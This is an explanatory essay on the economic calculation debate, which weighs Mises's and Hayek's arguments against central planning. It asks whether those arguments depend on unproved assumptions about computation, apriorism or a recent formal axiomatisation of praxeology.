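# Hayek's Knowledge Problem and the Economic Calculation Debate: Does the Argument Rest on Unprovable Assumptions about Computation?

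## What was the economic calculation debate, and what is the charge about computation?

The economic calculation debate is a long dispute among economists over whether a society that owns its factories, land and machinery in common could decide sensibly what to produce and how. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that it could not, because it would have no market prices for the things it uses in production. Friedrich Hayek (1945), also Austrian, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planning office could gather the knowledge that market prices reflect. Some defenders of planning reply that the Austrian case implicitly depends on an unproven belief about the limits of computation.

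### Prices, capital goods and planners

A price is what a buyer gives up for a good, usually money. Oskar Lange, the Polish economist who became the Austrians' best-known opponent, preferred a wider sense. Caldwell (1997) reports in *Hayek and Socialism* that Lange took prices to be the "terms on which alternatives are offered", so that an office could announce them without a market. Much of the debate depends on which sense a writer means.

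Capital goods are goods that people use to make other goods, such as machines, steel and factory buildings. Mises called them goods of a higher order, to distinguish them from goods ready for consumption. People can judge a bottle of wine by how much they want it, but nobody wants a blast furnace for its own sake, so its worth depends on everything it could help to make.

A central planner is an authority that decides production for a whole economy. Today it is usually imagined as an organisation with computers. Hayek observed that all economic activity is a kind of planning, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should make a single plan or many people should each plan using what they know.

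Suppose an engineer can build the same bridge with either 10 tonnes of steel and 100 hours of labour, or 6 tonnes and 180 hours. Engineering knowledge alone cannot settle the choice, because neither design uses less of both. If steel is 50 a tonne and labour is 2 an hour, the first design costs 700 and the second 660. If steel falls to 30, they cost 500 and 540, so the first becomes cheaper. Without prices, the engineer would have to ask what four tonnes of steel or eighty hours of labour could do elsewhere in the economy, and then ask the same about each of those other uses. Economic calculation avoids this by comparing the costs and results of alternative uses of resources in a common unit. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) gives the example of railway track, where platinum might make the technically better rail and the only reason not to use it is that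 it is scarcer than steel.

### A century of argument

The dispute grew out of the First World War. Otto Neurath, an Austrian sociologist and philosopher, had seen governments override prices and direct materials centrally, and he wanted this to continue in peacetime. He proposed, as Caldwell recounts, that a "natural accounting center" run the economy like one giant enterprise, in physical quantities and without money. Mises replied in 1920. In 1933 the English economist Henry Dickinson argued that a planning office could, in theory, solve the same equations that a market solves. Hayek published a translation of Mises's article in 1935 with essays of his own, and Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 with a scheme for market socialism, which combined public ownership with prices set and adjusted by a planning board. Hayek's 1945 essay shifted the debate to knowledge. Prominent economists of the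 early postwar years thought that Lange had won. Opinion changed in the 1980s, and in 1990 the American socialist Robert Heilbroner conceded in *The New Yorker* that Mises had been right, as Boettke and colleagues note at the start of their history. Computers then revived the debate. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) argued that computers already available in the West could work out a plan in units of labour time, and later writers have made similar claims for artificial intelligence.

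### Algorithms, running time and undecidability

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a machine can follow without using judgment. For example, a person can find the cheapest of a hundred suppliers' quotes by comparing the first two, keeping the lower one, and comparing it with each remaining quote in the same way. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, points out that Lange's scheme already had an algorithmic structure, in which planners look for shortages and surpluses, raise or lower prices accordingly, and then check again.

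An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it takes, given the size of the problem. Finding the lowest of a hundred quotes takes 99 comparisons, and finding the lowest of two hundred takes 199, so the work grows in proportion to the number of quotes. Suppose instead that a planner must approve or reject each of *n* projects that compete for the same inputs, and does so by trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Ten projects give 1,024 combinations. Fifty give about a million billion, which a computer checking a billion a second would finish in thirteen days. For a hundred projects, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years.

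This arithmetic shows only that trying every possibility is hopeless. Showing that the problem itself is hard requires a proof that no fast algorithm exists, and such proofs are rare. Computer scientists often rely instead on a hardness assumption, an unproved conjecture that no fast algorithm exists for some problem, and work out what follows from it.

A class of questions is undecidable, rather than just slow to answer, if no single algorithm can answer all of them correctly, however long it runs. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. A program that counts to ten will stop, while one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 2 until it reaches an even number will run for ever. Many cases are easy, like these, but the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

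### Three charges against the Austrians

Critics have made at least three complaints about Mises and Hayek, and they are easy to run together.

One complaint is that the argument begs the question by assuming the conclusion it should establish. Mises wrote that without a pricing mechanism "there is no economic calculation". If "economic calculation" simply means reckoning in market prices, this is true by definition and doesn't show that planners couldn't choose well in some other way. The complaint against Hayek concerns his claim that the data of the economic problem are never given to one mind and "can never be so given". A doubter will want a reason for the "never". Hayek thought that the planners were the ones arguing in a circle. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints, he objected to describing the task as using "available" resources to satisfy "existing"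 needs, since no planning body can know either in all the relevant detail.

Another complaint concerns apriorism, the view that we know the basic laws of economics by reasoning and that no observation could refute them. Mises held this view and derived a science he called praxeology from the premise that people act for purposes. According to Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, if a statistical study finds no unemployment among workers whose productivity is below the minimum wage, an economist of this school concludes that the study is flawed. A critic will ask whether any planned economy, however prosperous, could count as evidence against such an argument. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, quoted by Caldwell, was gentler, calling the warnings of Mises and Hayek about market socialism "brilliant guesses" that fell short of scientific propositions.

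The complaint about computation takes the argument to be, at bottom, about capacity. Boettke and colleagues, who reject this reading, find it in two articles of 2020 by the American economist Duncan Foley. On Foley's account, Mises held that a rational economy needs prices that balance supply and demand for millions of goods, and that finding those prices is beyond any central office. Foley thought this primitive, because Turing and others were at that very time laying the groundwork for machines that could handle problems of such a size. (The dates are a little unkind to Foley: Turing's paper came sixteen years after Mises's article.)

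A critic who reads Mises this way can argue that advances in computing have made his claim obsolete. A more ambitious reply is that the claim was never proved. "No central office can work out a good plan" covers every possible procedure, including those nobody has invented, so a long record of failed attempts would not prove it.

One of these complaints can be right even if another is wrong. For example, an argument can rely on a hardness assumption without being circular. The charges of apriorism and of unproved assumptions about computation are also in tension, because a fast enough program could refute a claim about computing capacity, while Mises thought that nobody could refute the laws of economics that way.

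### Three meanings of "unprovable"

The word "unprovable" is also ambiguous. In the loosest sense it describes a conjecture that nobody has proved yet. A recent example from computer science is the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of *n* switches and a list of conditions, each of which names three switches and a position for each. A condition holds if at least one of its switches is in the named position, and the task is to determine whether the switches can be set so that every condition holds. The hypothesis stated that the number of steps any algorithm needs for this puzzle grows exponentially with *n*, and is at least 2 to the power *cn* for some fixed *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, recounts how researchers used the hypothesis from 1999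 onward to derive the hardness of many other problems, until OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that it is false.

So an unproved conjecture can be a respectable assumption for decades and still be wrong. Refuting it may also change little in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm still amounts to trying every combination on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

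Logicians use "unprovable" more strictly, to mean that a statement cannot be derived from a given set of axioms. The interesting case is a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Geometers tried for some two thousand years to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, and learned in the nineteenth century that those axioms are compatible with both the postulate and its denial. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent list of axioms that a machine could write out, and that covers basic arithmetic, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. More effort cannot settle such a statement, though a new axiom might. Undecidability is a different idea, about whether an algorithm can answer every question in a class. Anyone who calls the case against planning unprovable in the logicians' sense would have to write down the axioms and show that neither the conclusion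 nor its negation follows from them.

People also call a claim unprovable when they mean that no observation could refute it, but such a claim can still have a proof, as the claim that 7 is prime does. Komendarczyk and colleagues wrote the foundations of praxeology as axioms in formal logic and derived several of Mises's laws from them, adding further premises where a law needed them. They also used the proof-checking program Lean to confirm that the base axioms do not contradict one another. These laws therefore have proofs, and Komendarczyk and colleagues still hold that statistics cannot refute them. A sceptic can still question whether the axioms describe real people and real economies. The system does not yet reach the calculation argument, because production, money and the planner's problem are left to future work.

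### Whose argument?

The right verdict may also depend on whose argument it is. Mises objected in 1920 that socialism lacked a common unit for capital goods, and a faster calculator does not obviously supply one. But he also wrote that the mind of one man is "too weak" to grasp the importance of countless capital goods. Cottrell and Cockshott cite that passage and ask whether, if the obstacle is the weakness of the human mind, something other than a human mind might overcome it.

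Hayek's position is harder to pin down because his argument changed. According to Caldwell, the obstacles to planning that Hayek listed in 1935 included hundreds of thousands of equations that planners would have to solve repeatedly. Ten years later, Hayek granted that the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic" for anyone who had all the relevant information, and argued that the whole difficulty was that nobody has it. Cottrell and Cockshott report that the Austrian-school economist Don Lavoie criticized Hayek for mentioning the equations at all, because this gave the impression that better computers might be relevant.

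Later writers disagree about how much computation matters to the argument. ECAEF's *The information in the price*, a present-day statement of Hayek's case, says that his reason "was not about computation". *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), written in favour of planning, reports that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an issue, and treats the planner's ignorance of what to compute as the remaining objection. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) quotes Hayek on dispersed knowledge, meaning facts about local conditions, skills and wants that are divided among many people, but also makes a separate point about computation. If the best allocation took exponential time to find, its efficiency would be irrelevant in practice. That condition still needs support. Komendarczyk and colleagues hope to go further and show that a policy-maker's allocation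 problem is undecidable.

Some followers argue both that planning would take too much computation and that no amount of computation would make it work. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's article, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev repeated a quip by another Soviet economist, Nikolai Fedorenko, that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and balanced plan for a single year. A few lines later, Maltsev added that Mises had proved that even 30,000 years of computer time would not make socialism work.

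## What did Mises argue in 1920?

Mises argued against a form of socialism in which the community owns every mine, factory and machine, and one authority directs their use. Households receive coupons for goods such as beer and cigars. They trade these goods with one another and may even use money. But nobody can buy or sell a blast furnace, because the community never gives up ownership of one. Such a society would have prices for cigars but none for blast furnaces, and Mises's argument is about the consequences of those missing prices.

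Others had noticed the difficulty before Mises. In *Posing the Problem*, Steele (1981) finds a hint of it in the German economist Hermann Gossen in 1854 and all the essentials in a 1902 paper by the Dutch economist Nikolaas Pierson. Hayek later placed that paper directly before Mises's essay in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (Pierson, Mises and colleagues, 1935).

### The argument in steps

Mises did not number his steps, but they come to this:

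1. To choose rationally among methods of production, people need a common unit for comparing costs and results.
2. For capital goods, only money prices supply such a unit.
3. Money prices for capital goods arise only when separate owners exchange those goods.
4. Common ownership ends that exchange.
5. Therefore an economy under common ownership cannot choose rationally among methods of production.

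The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of planning has to reject at least one of them. Premise 4 is nearly true by definition, since a sole owner has nobody to trade with. Premise 3 is true by definition if "price" means the result of a trade between owners, but in Lange's wider sense of "price" it is a disputed claim about the world.

Premise 2 is also a claim about the world, and it covers every possible unit. Mises defended it by elimination, rejecting physical quantities and hours of labour. The German sociologist Max Weber, who reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, added that nothing was gained by assuming that a serious effort would find a suitable method. Steele reports that Weber thought exact accounting without money "impossible in principle". Neither man proved that there were no other candidates.

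Premise 1 combines a definition with a separate claim about people. Choosing rationally here means reaching a given end while sacrificing as little as possible of other ends, and the claim is that people need a common unit to do this.

### Rubber and wood

Steele's example is similar to the two bridge designs, but it measures both inputs in the same physical unit. He first gave it in tons of rubber and timber, and simplified it in a later book. A factory can make the same widget in three ways. Method A takes 5 lb of rubber and 5 lb of wood, method B takes 5 and 4, and method C takes 4 and 5. An engineer can discard A at once, because B makes the same widget with less wood. But she can't choose between B and C. Adding up the pounds doesn't help, because both methods use nine and a pound of rubber may not matter as much as a pound of wood.

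If rubber costs 2 a pound and wood costs 3, B costs 22 and C costs 23. If the two prices are swapped, B costs 23 and C costs 22. B is the cheaper method whenever rubber costs less than wood. So the engineer lacks the value of a pound of rubber relative to a pound of wood, and she cannot get this ratio from the physical quantities alone.

The example doesn't show that the ratio has to come from a market. Steele asserts that separately, when he says that market prices are the only method. Suppose that the only other use for wood is stools and the only other use for rubber is boots, and that a spare pound makes one stool or one pair of boots. Choosing between B and C then means choosing between a stool and a pair of boots. Mises accepted that people can make such choices without calculating. He thought a socialist society could easily decide whether it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to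 500 of oil, and that a lone farmer could choose between grazing and hunting. Choosing without calculating becomes difficult when the rubber goes into tyres for lorries that carry nearly everything.

Steele thinks Mises conceded too much here. In a passage that Greenwood (2006) quotes in *Commensurability and beyond*, Steele objects that planners cannot sensibly decide how much wine and oil to make if they don't know what each costs to produce. That seems right about planning output, though people could still say which of two batches of finished goods they prefer.

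### Is this about computing power?

According to Mises, people need a common unit only when production is complicated enough, because the human mind is limited. Greenwood takes complexity to be the root of the whole argument. The 1920 essay doesn't count equations, estimate how long a calculation would take, or mention machines. But if planners could rank every possible collection of consumer goods, knew every technique and every stock of materials, and could examine every feasible plan, they could pick the plan with the best result without a common unit. People use a unit because they cannot carry out that search.

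Mises granted that planners "may know exactly what goods are most urgently needed". He also granted that they might value a machine by working out which satisfactions people would lose without it, which is close to what economists now call a shadow price. But he objected that planners could not turn that value into a money price. He also held that people can rank satisfactions but cannot measure them, which would explain why planners could not add up losses of different kinds.

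Mises's followers disagree about what kind of obstacle this is. The American economist Joseph Salerno insists that it is a problem of calculation, not knowledge. In *Ludwig von Mises as Social Rationalist*, he points out that Mises, especially in later work, explicitly assumed that the planners had full knowledge. Yet in a postscript to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Salerno explains the planners' failure with a claim about the capacity of human minds only. He says that a single human mind, even with all the facts, could not find the best allocation or even survey the problem.

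Dekker and Quintas (2026), in *The evolving concept of rationality in the work of Ludwig von Mises*, argue that in 1920 Mises treated rationality as a property of an economic system rather than of a person. Money and bookkeeping are "scaffolds" that developed over centuries, and without them even a clever person would not know what to do. On this reading, a quicker mind would not help much, because the numbers it needs come from bidding among many owners. Mises never asked whether a machine could manage without those numbers.

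### Neurath and calculation in kind

Neurath thought that planners needed no common unit, and he rejected both money and labour hours. During the First World War he had run a section of the Austrian Ministry of War, briefly with the reluctant help of Mises, according to *Political Economy*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Neurath. His method, calculation in kind, was to describe each possible plan by its effects on living conditions, such as food, housing, working hours and illness. A central office would collect statistics from every industry and draw up alternative plans, and the people's representatives would choose one, as Thomas Uebel explains in his introduction to Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004). Neurath held that this choice required judgment that no formula could replace.

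Mises replied that this works for consumer goods but fails for the goods used to produce them. His example was a new railway, which would make some goods cheaper to transport but use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. Without a common unit, nobody can tell whether the saving exceeds the cost. The authorities could still order the railway built, but only on the basis of "vague estimates".

Neurath's best reply was that money prices leave out too much to settle such questions either. Mises had already conceded part of this. He wrote that a waterworks may spoil a waterfall, whose beauty will not appear in the accounts, though people should certainly weigh it. Greenwood uses this example to reject the philosopher John O'Neill's reading that Mises reduced rational choice to mechanical calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a power station on the site would produce electricity worth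 100, cost 60 to build and run, and drive away tourists who spend 15. People can use these prices to calculate that keeping the waterfall means giving up 25, but they must still judge whether its beauty is worth that much.

Neurath offered no way to arrive at the figure of 60, which stands for steel, cement and labour that other projects could have used. Greenwood, though otherwise sympathetic, concludes that Neurath never adequately explained how to value the means of production.

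Cottrell and Cockshott try to supply one. They agree with Mises that anyone making a local decision by arithmetic needs a common denominator, but they argue that a system optimising the whole economy at once might not. A butterfly weighs the energy its wing movements use against the nectar they may bring, without doing arithmetic. They suggest that artificial neural networks could do something similar for a plan. The butterfly shows that control without explicit arithmetic is possible, but it is weak evidence about economies, which have millions of people with different aims. Cottrell and Cockshott also acknowledge, in a footnote to the same paper, that Cockshott's own method for balancing a plan worked by minimising a single number.

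### Hours of labour as the unit

Marxists already had a unit to replace money, the hour of labour. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, wrote that society could simply calculate how many hours of labour a steam engine or a bushel of wheat contained, and plan accordingly. Mises agreed that labour was the only serious alternative to money, but raised two objections.

One concerns natural resources. Product P takes 8 hours of work and two units of a raw material, and product Q takes 9 hours and one unit. Each unit takes an hour to extract, so both products take 10 hours in total. But P uses twice as much of the material, so treating P and Q as equivalent is a mistake if the material is scarce.

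Cottrell and Cockshott propose that planners fund research into substitutes and charge the hours to the industries that use the material. If that adds half an hour to each unit of material, P counts as 11 hours of labour and Q as 10.5, which is the ranking Mises wanted. But the half-hour depends on how much research the planners fund, and Cottrell and Cockshott concede that no simple algorithm can settle that. They also reply that markets can manage natural resources badly. As American farming spread west, the newest land was often the most productive, so the market gave farmers no reason to conserve soil, and the Dust Bowl followed. This counts against the claim that prices always reflect scarcity, but it doesn't settle how many research hours a labour accountant should add.

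The other objection is that an hour of skilled work is not the same as an hour of simple work, and that we can convert one into the other only by using the market's valuation of their products. Cottrell and Cockshott would treat a skill like a machine, as something that takes labour to produce and wears out with use. If training a worker takes 8,000 hours and the worker uses the skill for 40,000, each skilled hour counts as 1.2 simple ones. Some of the training hours are also skilled, so the planners recalculate with the new figure and repeat until it stops changing. If a quarter of the training hours come from people with the same skill, the figure ends at about 1.21.

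This procedure isn't arbitrary, although Mises said any conversion would have to be. But it measures what it takes to produce a skill, while Mises was asking what the skill's products are worth to people. A gifted painter and a dull one may have had the same training. Cottrell and Cockshott would grade workers by productivity where it is measurable and let consumer demand guide output.

Their stronger complaint is that Mises held labour hours to a stricter standard than money. He admitted that money had "serious defects" but concluded that it always suffices for practical purposes, while he rejected labour hours altogether because of two defects. To compare the two units fairly, he would have had to ask how large the errors are with each.

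### Could publicly owned firms trade with each other?

Mises considered whether a socialist government could obtain prices by letting its coal industry sell to its iron industry. He answered that no price can form unless each industry owns the means of production it uses. That would be syndicalism, in which the workers of each industry own it, rather than socialism.

He used the same dilemma in an appendix to *Socialism* (Mises, 1922) against Karl Polányi, who wanted the political community to own the means of production and associations of producers to control them. For Mises, the owner of a thing is whoever has the final say over its use. If the community has the final say, there is no market, and if the associations have it, there is no socialism. The German economist Eduard Heimann proposed instead that publicly owned industries charge their average cost. Mises called this circular, because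 the cost of using steel is the value of what it could have been used to make elsewhere, and planners need a price for steel to find that out.

The dilemma is less clear-cut than it looks, because managers of large companies also control property that mostly belongs to other people. Mises answered that these managers own shares or hope to, and that they lose if the business does badly. This answer is about incentives, so it fits poorly with his statement that the calculation problem would remain even if everyone under socialism worked with full zeal. Salerno gives a different reason, which is that appointed managers would bid according to whatever rewards the planners had set, and the planners would already need to know what the inputs were worth to set those rewards well.

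### An economy that never changes

Mises made one large exception, for an economy in which the same events recur forever. "The static state can dispense with economic calculation," he wrote. A socialist government that took over such an economy in good working order could repeat last year's instructions, copying the allocation of resources that the market had already found.

Mises regarded this as only a thought experiment. Wants, techniques and resources are always changing, and socialism would add to this change by levelling incomes, which alters what people buy. His argument therefore depends on change, but he did not say how much is needed. He expected remembered methods to prevent a complete collapse "for a time", while fitting conditions less and less well.

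In his reply to Heimann, Mises placed the main difficulty in investment, where a decision binds people for decades and today's demand for consumer goods is a poor guide. Market prices don't remove that difficulty because, as Steele points out, a firm has to anticipate future prices, and current ones are only a convenient starting point. Mises could claim only that owners had a better basis for guessing than planners did.

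### What "impossible" meant

The essay's best-known sentence is "Socialism is the abolition of rational economy." Mises expected that under socialism thousands of factories would still run and the authorities would still issue orders, but that the authorities could not tell whether they were wasting labour and materials. He thought people might still act rationally in "trivial and secondary matters". He also qualified his statement that socialism would have no economy at all with the words "in our sense of the term".

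Dekker and Quintas take Mises to mean that planners could not rationally determine the most economical means to their own ends. They also stress that he was comparing money with the alternatives and never called it perfect. "Rational" here is narrower than in his later praxeology, which counted all purposeful action as rational, including a planner's uninformed orders. Salerno insists on a stronger reading, that a socialist economy is "really and truly and literally impossible". Mises's passages on vague estimates fit the milder reading better, though he also predicted a "senseless output", which suggests something worse than ordinary inefficiency.

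Neither reading can be tested quickly against existing states. Mises said that events in Soviet Russia and Hungary proved nothing, because Russians were still producing for markets and valuing goods in money wherever they could. He also called public enterprises in capitalist countries an "oasis" that relied on the prices around it. Salerno later extended this argument to the Soviet Union, whose planners could watch and copy the capitalist world.

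Mises was addressing people who expected socialism to be the more rational system, and he did not offer the result as a case against socialism as such. Someone who wanted common ownership on ethical grounds, and would accept fewer goods to have it, had no reason to change their mind.

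## Does Mises's argument rest on apriorism?

Mises did not mention praxeology when he made his case against socialism in 1920. He worked out his method in essays of the late 1920s and early 1930s, and set it out in full in *Human Action* in 1949. By then he was a committed apriorist, and he counted the case against socialism among the results of his method. If the case depends on that method, anyone who rejects the method can ignore it. Otherwise, its premises need ordinary support, some of which may have to come from observation.

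### The action axiom

Praxeology starts from the axiom that human beings act, which is to say that they use means to reach ends. Taking medicine for a cold is an action in this sense, but an involuntary sneeze is not. Mises thought that people act only if they are dissatisfied with how things are, can imagine something better, and expect that doing something could help.

Mises considered the action axiom certain because denying it is self-defeating. Anyone who argues that people never act is trying to convince somebody, which is an action. The reasoning is sound, but it proves less than he needed. Saying "nobody is speaking" is also self-defeating, but it shows only that one person is speaking at that moment. Similarly, denying the axiom shows only that at least one person has acted at least once, not that everyone acts all the time or that people rank their ends consistently.

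Mises wanted to derive economic laws from the axiom, as geometers derive theorems. He thought experience could not test these laws, because every historical event has many causes and economics has no constants like those of physics. Observation still matters on this view, since it shows which laws apply to a given case. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, people who accuse Austrians of rejecting empirical analysis have misunderstood what Mises meant by praxeology. Mises also used some premises he knew to be empirical. As Komendarczyk and colleagues point out, he said that people's dislike of labour was "not of a categorial and aprioristic character".

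### The axioms written out

Mises wrote in prose, where a premise can slip in unnoticed. The axiom system that Komendarczyk and colleagues published in 2026 makes each premise visible. Its language has five sorts of object, which are actors, actions, ends, things and times. It also has six primitive relations, meaning relations that the system uses without defining them:

- an actor performs an action at a time;
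- an action is available to an actor at a time;
- an action aims at an end;
- an action uses a thing;
- an actor at a given time ranks one end above another;
- one time comes before another.

The base axioms include the assumptions that each actor performs exactly one action at a time, that every action has exactly one end, and that an actor can rank any two available ends. Another is that somewhere two available actions compete for the same thing. It follows that anyone choosing between different ends gives one up, and the best end given up is the opportunity cost.

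To show that the axioms don't contradict one another, Komendarczyk and colleagues described an imaginary world in which all of them hold. Its only inhabitant is Robinson Crusoe, who can forage, build a net, build a boat, and fish from the shore or at sea. His history never ends because one axiom gives every moment a successor. He alternates between shore and sea because another axiom requires that whatever he uses always has another available use that he forgoes. The proof checker Lean confirmed that this world satisfies every base axiom, so the base axioms are consistent.

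The law of diminishing marginal utility shows how much a prose argument can hide. It states that each extra unit of a good goes to a less urgent use than the units before it. Mises wrote that the idea of action already implies this law, but the base axioms do not yield it. Komendarczyk and colleagues had to add five premises:

| Premise | What it says |
|---|---|
| MU0 | A person assigns each unit of a good to at most one end. |
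| MU1 | A person assigns a unit only to an end that the good can serve. |
| MU2 | Any unit of a good can serve the same ends as any other unit. |
| MU3 | At least one good is too scarce to serve every end that it could serve. |
| MU4 | Nobody uses a good for a lower end while a higher end that it could serve goes without. |

Suppose Crusoe has three buckets of water. He ranks drinking first, then cooking, washing and watering the garden, and each takes one bucket. He uses his buckets for the first three. If he loses one, he stops washing, and his least urgent remaining use is cooking, which he ranks above washing. The proof of this single step uses MU0, MU1 and the ranking. Repeating the step for the next bucket requires MU4. MU2 defines "another unit", and MU3 excludes a world without scarcity.

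The law also depends on how one counts units. If a cabin takes thirty logs, the unit for that purpose is thirty logs. Someone who counted single logs would find the first twenty-nine worth nothing and the thirtieth worth a whole cabin, so marginal utility would seem to rise.

Komendarczyk and colleagues believe that the added premises were always part of what Mises meant by acting, and that they have diagnosed his reasoning rather than corrected it. They may be right about Mises, but his defence of the action axiom doesn't extend to the added premises. Someone who says that people sometimes water the garden while they go thirsty denies MU4, and the denial is not self-defeating. A follower of Mises could make MU4 part of the definition of "action", but then it would no longer be certain that people act in that sense. The base axioms contain a similar assumption, since they require people to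 rank even ends they have never chosen. Komendarczyk and colleagues call this an idealisation that no finite record of choices could certify.

### Is the method empty?

In 1938, the English economist Terence Hutchison attacked this kind of theory in *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory*. He argued that a statement that no conceivable observation could contradict gives us no information about the world, and that much of pure economic theory consists of such statements.

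The 2026 system lets us check his complaint precisely. Under its axioms, the end a person pursues is always the one they rank highest. Komendarczyk and colleagues show that any conduct that satisfies the axioms about action fits some ranking. If Crusoe builds a boat, he preferred to build up his equipment, and if he forages, he preferred to eat now. The axioms about preference therefore rule out nothing he might do. His opportunity cost is even harder to observe. Komendarczyk and colleagues describe two worlds in which Crusoe has the same options and makes the same choices, but the best thing he gives up is fishing in one and foraging in the other.

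Mises answered such critics by agreeing that his theorems were already contained in his axioms, but said that the same is true of geometry, and nobody thinks that Pythagoras's theorem teaches us nothing. The comparison is fair, but a surveyor who uses the theorem still has to check that the ground is flat. Mises's American student Murray Rothbard defended the method differently in 1957. He was willing to call the action axiom empirical in a broad sense, because everyone knows from inner experience that people act, but he thought it was too evident to need testing. This defense works better for the bare axiom than for MU4. Hutchison was right that such theory cannot by itself predict how an economy will perform, but the deductions are still useful because they show what else anyone who accepts the premises must accept.

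The American philosopher Robert Nozick found a difficulty in Mises's theory in 1977. Mises's followers hold that a choice always reveals a preference and never indifference. But the law of diminishing marginal utility applies to units of the same good, and two cans of a drink seem to be units of the same good only if the buyer is indifferent between them. Walter Block, who later worked on the 2026 system, replied in 1980 that a buyer may be indifferent before choosing, but not after picking one. In saying so, he accepted that people can be in a state of mind that no choice reveals, which is most of what Nozick's objection requires.

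The American economist Bryan Caplan (1999) made the same point in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*. A man who takes the green sweater may know that he would have been just as happy with the blue one. An article on Mises Wire replies that Caplan mistakes a theory of action for applied psychology. Austrians can leave feelings out, but they still have to say when two things count as the same good. Under MU2, that depends on which ends each thing can serve. Komendarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantive assumption, and they don't try to settle the dispute over indifference.

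The dispute does little harm to the calculation argument. A price per tonne of steel and a planner's count of the tonnes available both make sense only if one tonne is as good as another. Nozick and Caplan do damage the claim that the whole theory follows from the fact that people act.

### Which steps follow from the axiom?

Almost every step of Mises's 1920 argument needs more than that fact. The exception is the claim that common ownership ends exchange in capital goods, which follows from the meaning of exchange. Komendarczyk and colleagues plan to add ownership and exchange to their system, with an axiom that the two parties to an exchange must be different actors. These additions would be enough to derive the claim.

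Mises also held that capital goods can have prices only if separate owners trade them. The economist Andy Denis disagrees, arguing that calculation requires several people to have separate control over the means of production, and that public ownership allows this. Mises would presumably give him the answer he gave Polányi, that whoever has the final say over a thing owns it. The fact that people act can't settle this disagreement.

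Praxeology lends more support to the claim that only money prices supply a common unit, because it treats satisfactions as ranked, not measured. The American economist Robert Murphy makes a related point in *Socialism: The Calculation Problem Is Not the Knowledge Problem*. A baker's oven has a temperature that can be measured with a thermometer, but its economic value isn't a physical fact like temperature, because it depends on what people everywhere want and expect. Murphy concludes that only a market can supply that value. Value isn't a physical property under the 2026 axioms either, but they don't imply that finding it requires a market. Crusoe, for example, values a bucket of water by the washing he would have to give up. His method may fail in a society of millions who rank things differently, but showing that it must fail requires a further argument.

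The remaining premise is that people need a common unit to choose rationally among methods of production. Crusoe builds a net and a boat, both capital goods, without such a unit, and his world satisfies every base axiom. So the axioms cannot imply that production always needs one. Mises claimed this only of production too complicated for the human mind to survey, and the action axiom does not specify how complicated production is or how much a mind can survey. In the 2026 system, people start with complete rankings and never have to work anything out. The conclusion that planners cannot choose rationally also requires the narrow sense of "rational" from 1920, since in *Human Action* every action is rational.

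Komendarczyk and colleagues have not derived the calculation argument, because their system doesn't yet cover ownership, exchange or money. It also can't yet value goods that can substitute for one another. If water and some other good could both serve the same end, losing a bucket of water would matter only as much as whatever Crusoe gave up after reallocating his remaining goods. Komendarczyk and colleagues leave this problem for later, though it resembles the one about rubber and wood, which are partial substitutes in making a widget.

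The 1920 argument therefore doesn't rest on apriorism, and apriorism could not make it certain. Someone who rejects praxeology can still accept that modern production is complicated, that minds are limited and that nobody has found a good substitute for prices. A follower of Mises could accept the action axiom and still think someone may have found such a substitute.

### Is the lack of prices costly or fatal?

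In *Is Socialism Really "Impossible"?* (2004), Caplan accepted that planners without prices would have no numbers with which to find the cheapest way of making things, but asked how much that would matter. His main thesis was that if less calculation brings some chaos, it doesn't follow that no calculation brings complete chaos. David Gordon of the Mises Institute, who quotes this thesis in The Mises Review's *Must Economies Be Rational?* (2004), illustrates it with the minimum wage. A standard argument shows that a minimum wage above what employers find profitable causes some unemployment, but not that it causes mass unemployment.

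Suppose that a market economy produces 100 units of output and that the lack of prices reduces a socialist economy's output by *L*. Theory might show that *L* is greater than zero. If *L* is 5, people are slightly poorer, but if it is 80, many may starve. Caplan used Mises's own method to argue that pure theory cannot distinguish these cases. Mises insisted that economic theory contains no quantitative laws, and he accepted that Crusoe could manage without prices. Caplan asked whether Crusoe's one-man socialism would break down when his companion Friday arrived, or when a dozen others did. If socialism works for one person but fails for millions, the difference must be one of degree.

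Caplan even doubted that theory could show *L* to be positive. Mises had admitted that prices mislead when some costs fall on outsiders. Suppose a factory can make a batch of dye for 50 by a dirty process or for 60 by a clean one, and the dirty process does 30 worth of damage to fishermen downstream. A manager who calculates from prices chooses the dirty process, at a true cost of 80, while one who tossed a coin would average 70. Gordon replies that somewhat misleading prices must be better than none at all. This is plausible for an economy as a whole, but it is a judgment about how often prices mislead and by how much.

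Gordon has a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. When Mises rejected quantitative laws, he meant laws with constant units, such as a fixed amount of chaos for each factory nationalised. He could still use rough words like "chaos", just as we can call a man bald without saying how many hairs he would need to stop being bald. But we find out that a man is bald by looking at him, whereas Mises claimed to know that a large economy without prices would be chaotic before anybody had seen one. Gordon thinks this is obvious, since an economy could hardly get beyond a primitive level with no way to allocate resources efficiently. He may be right, but he is relying on a general sense of how economies work, which experience can correct.

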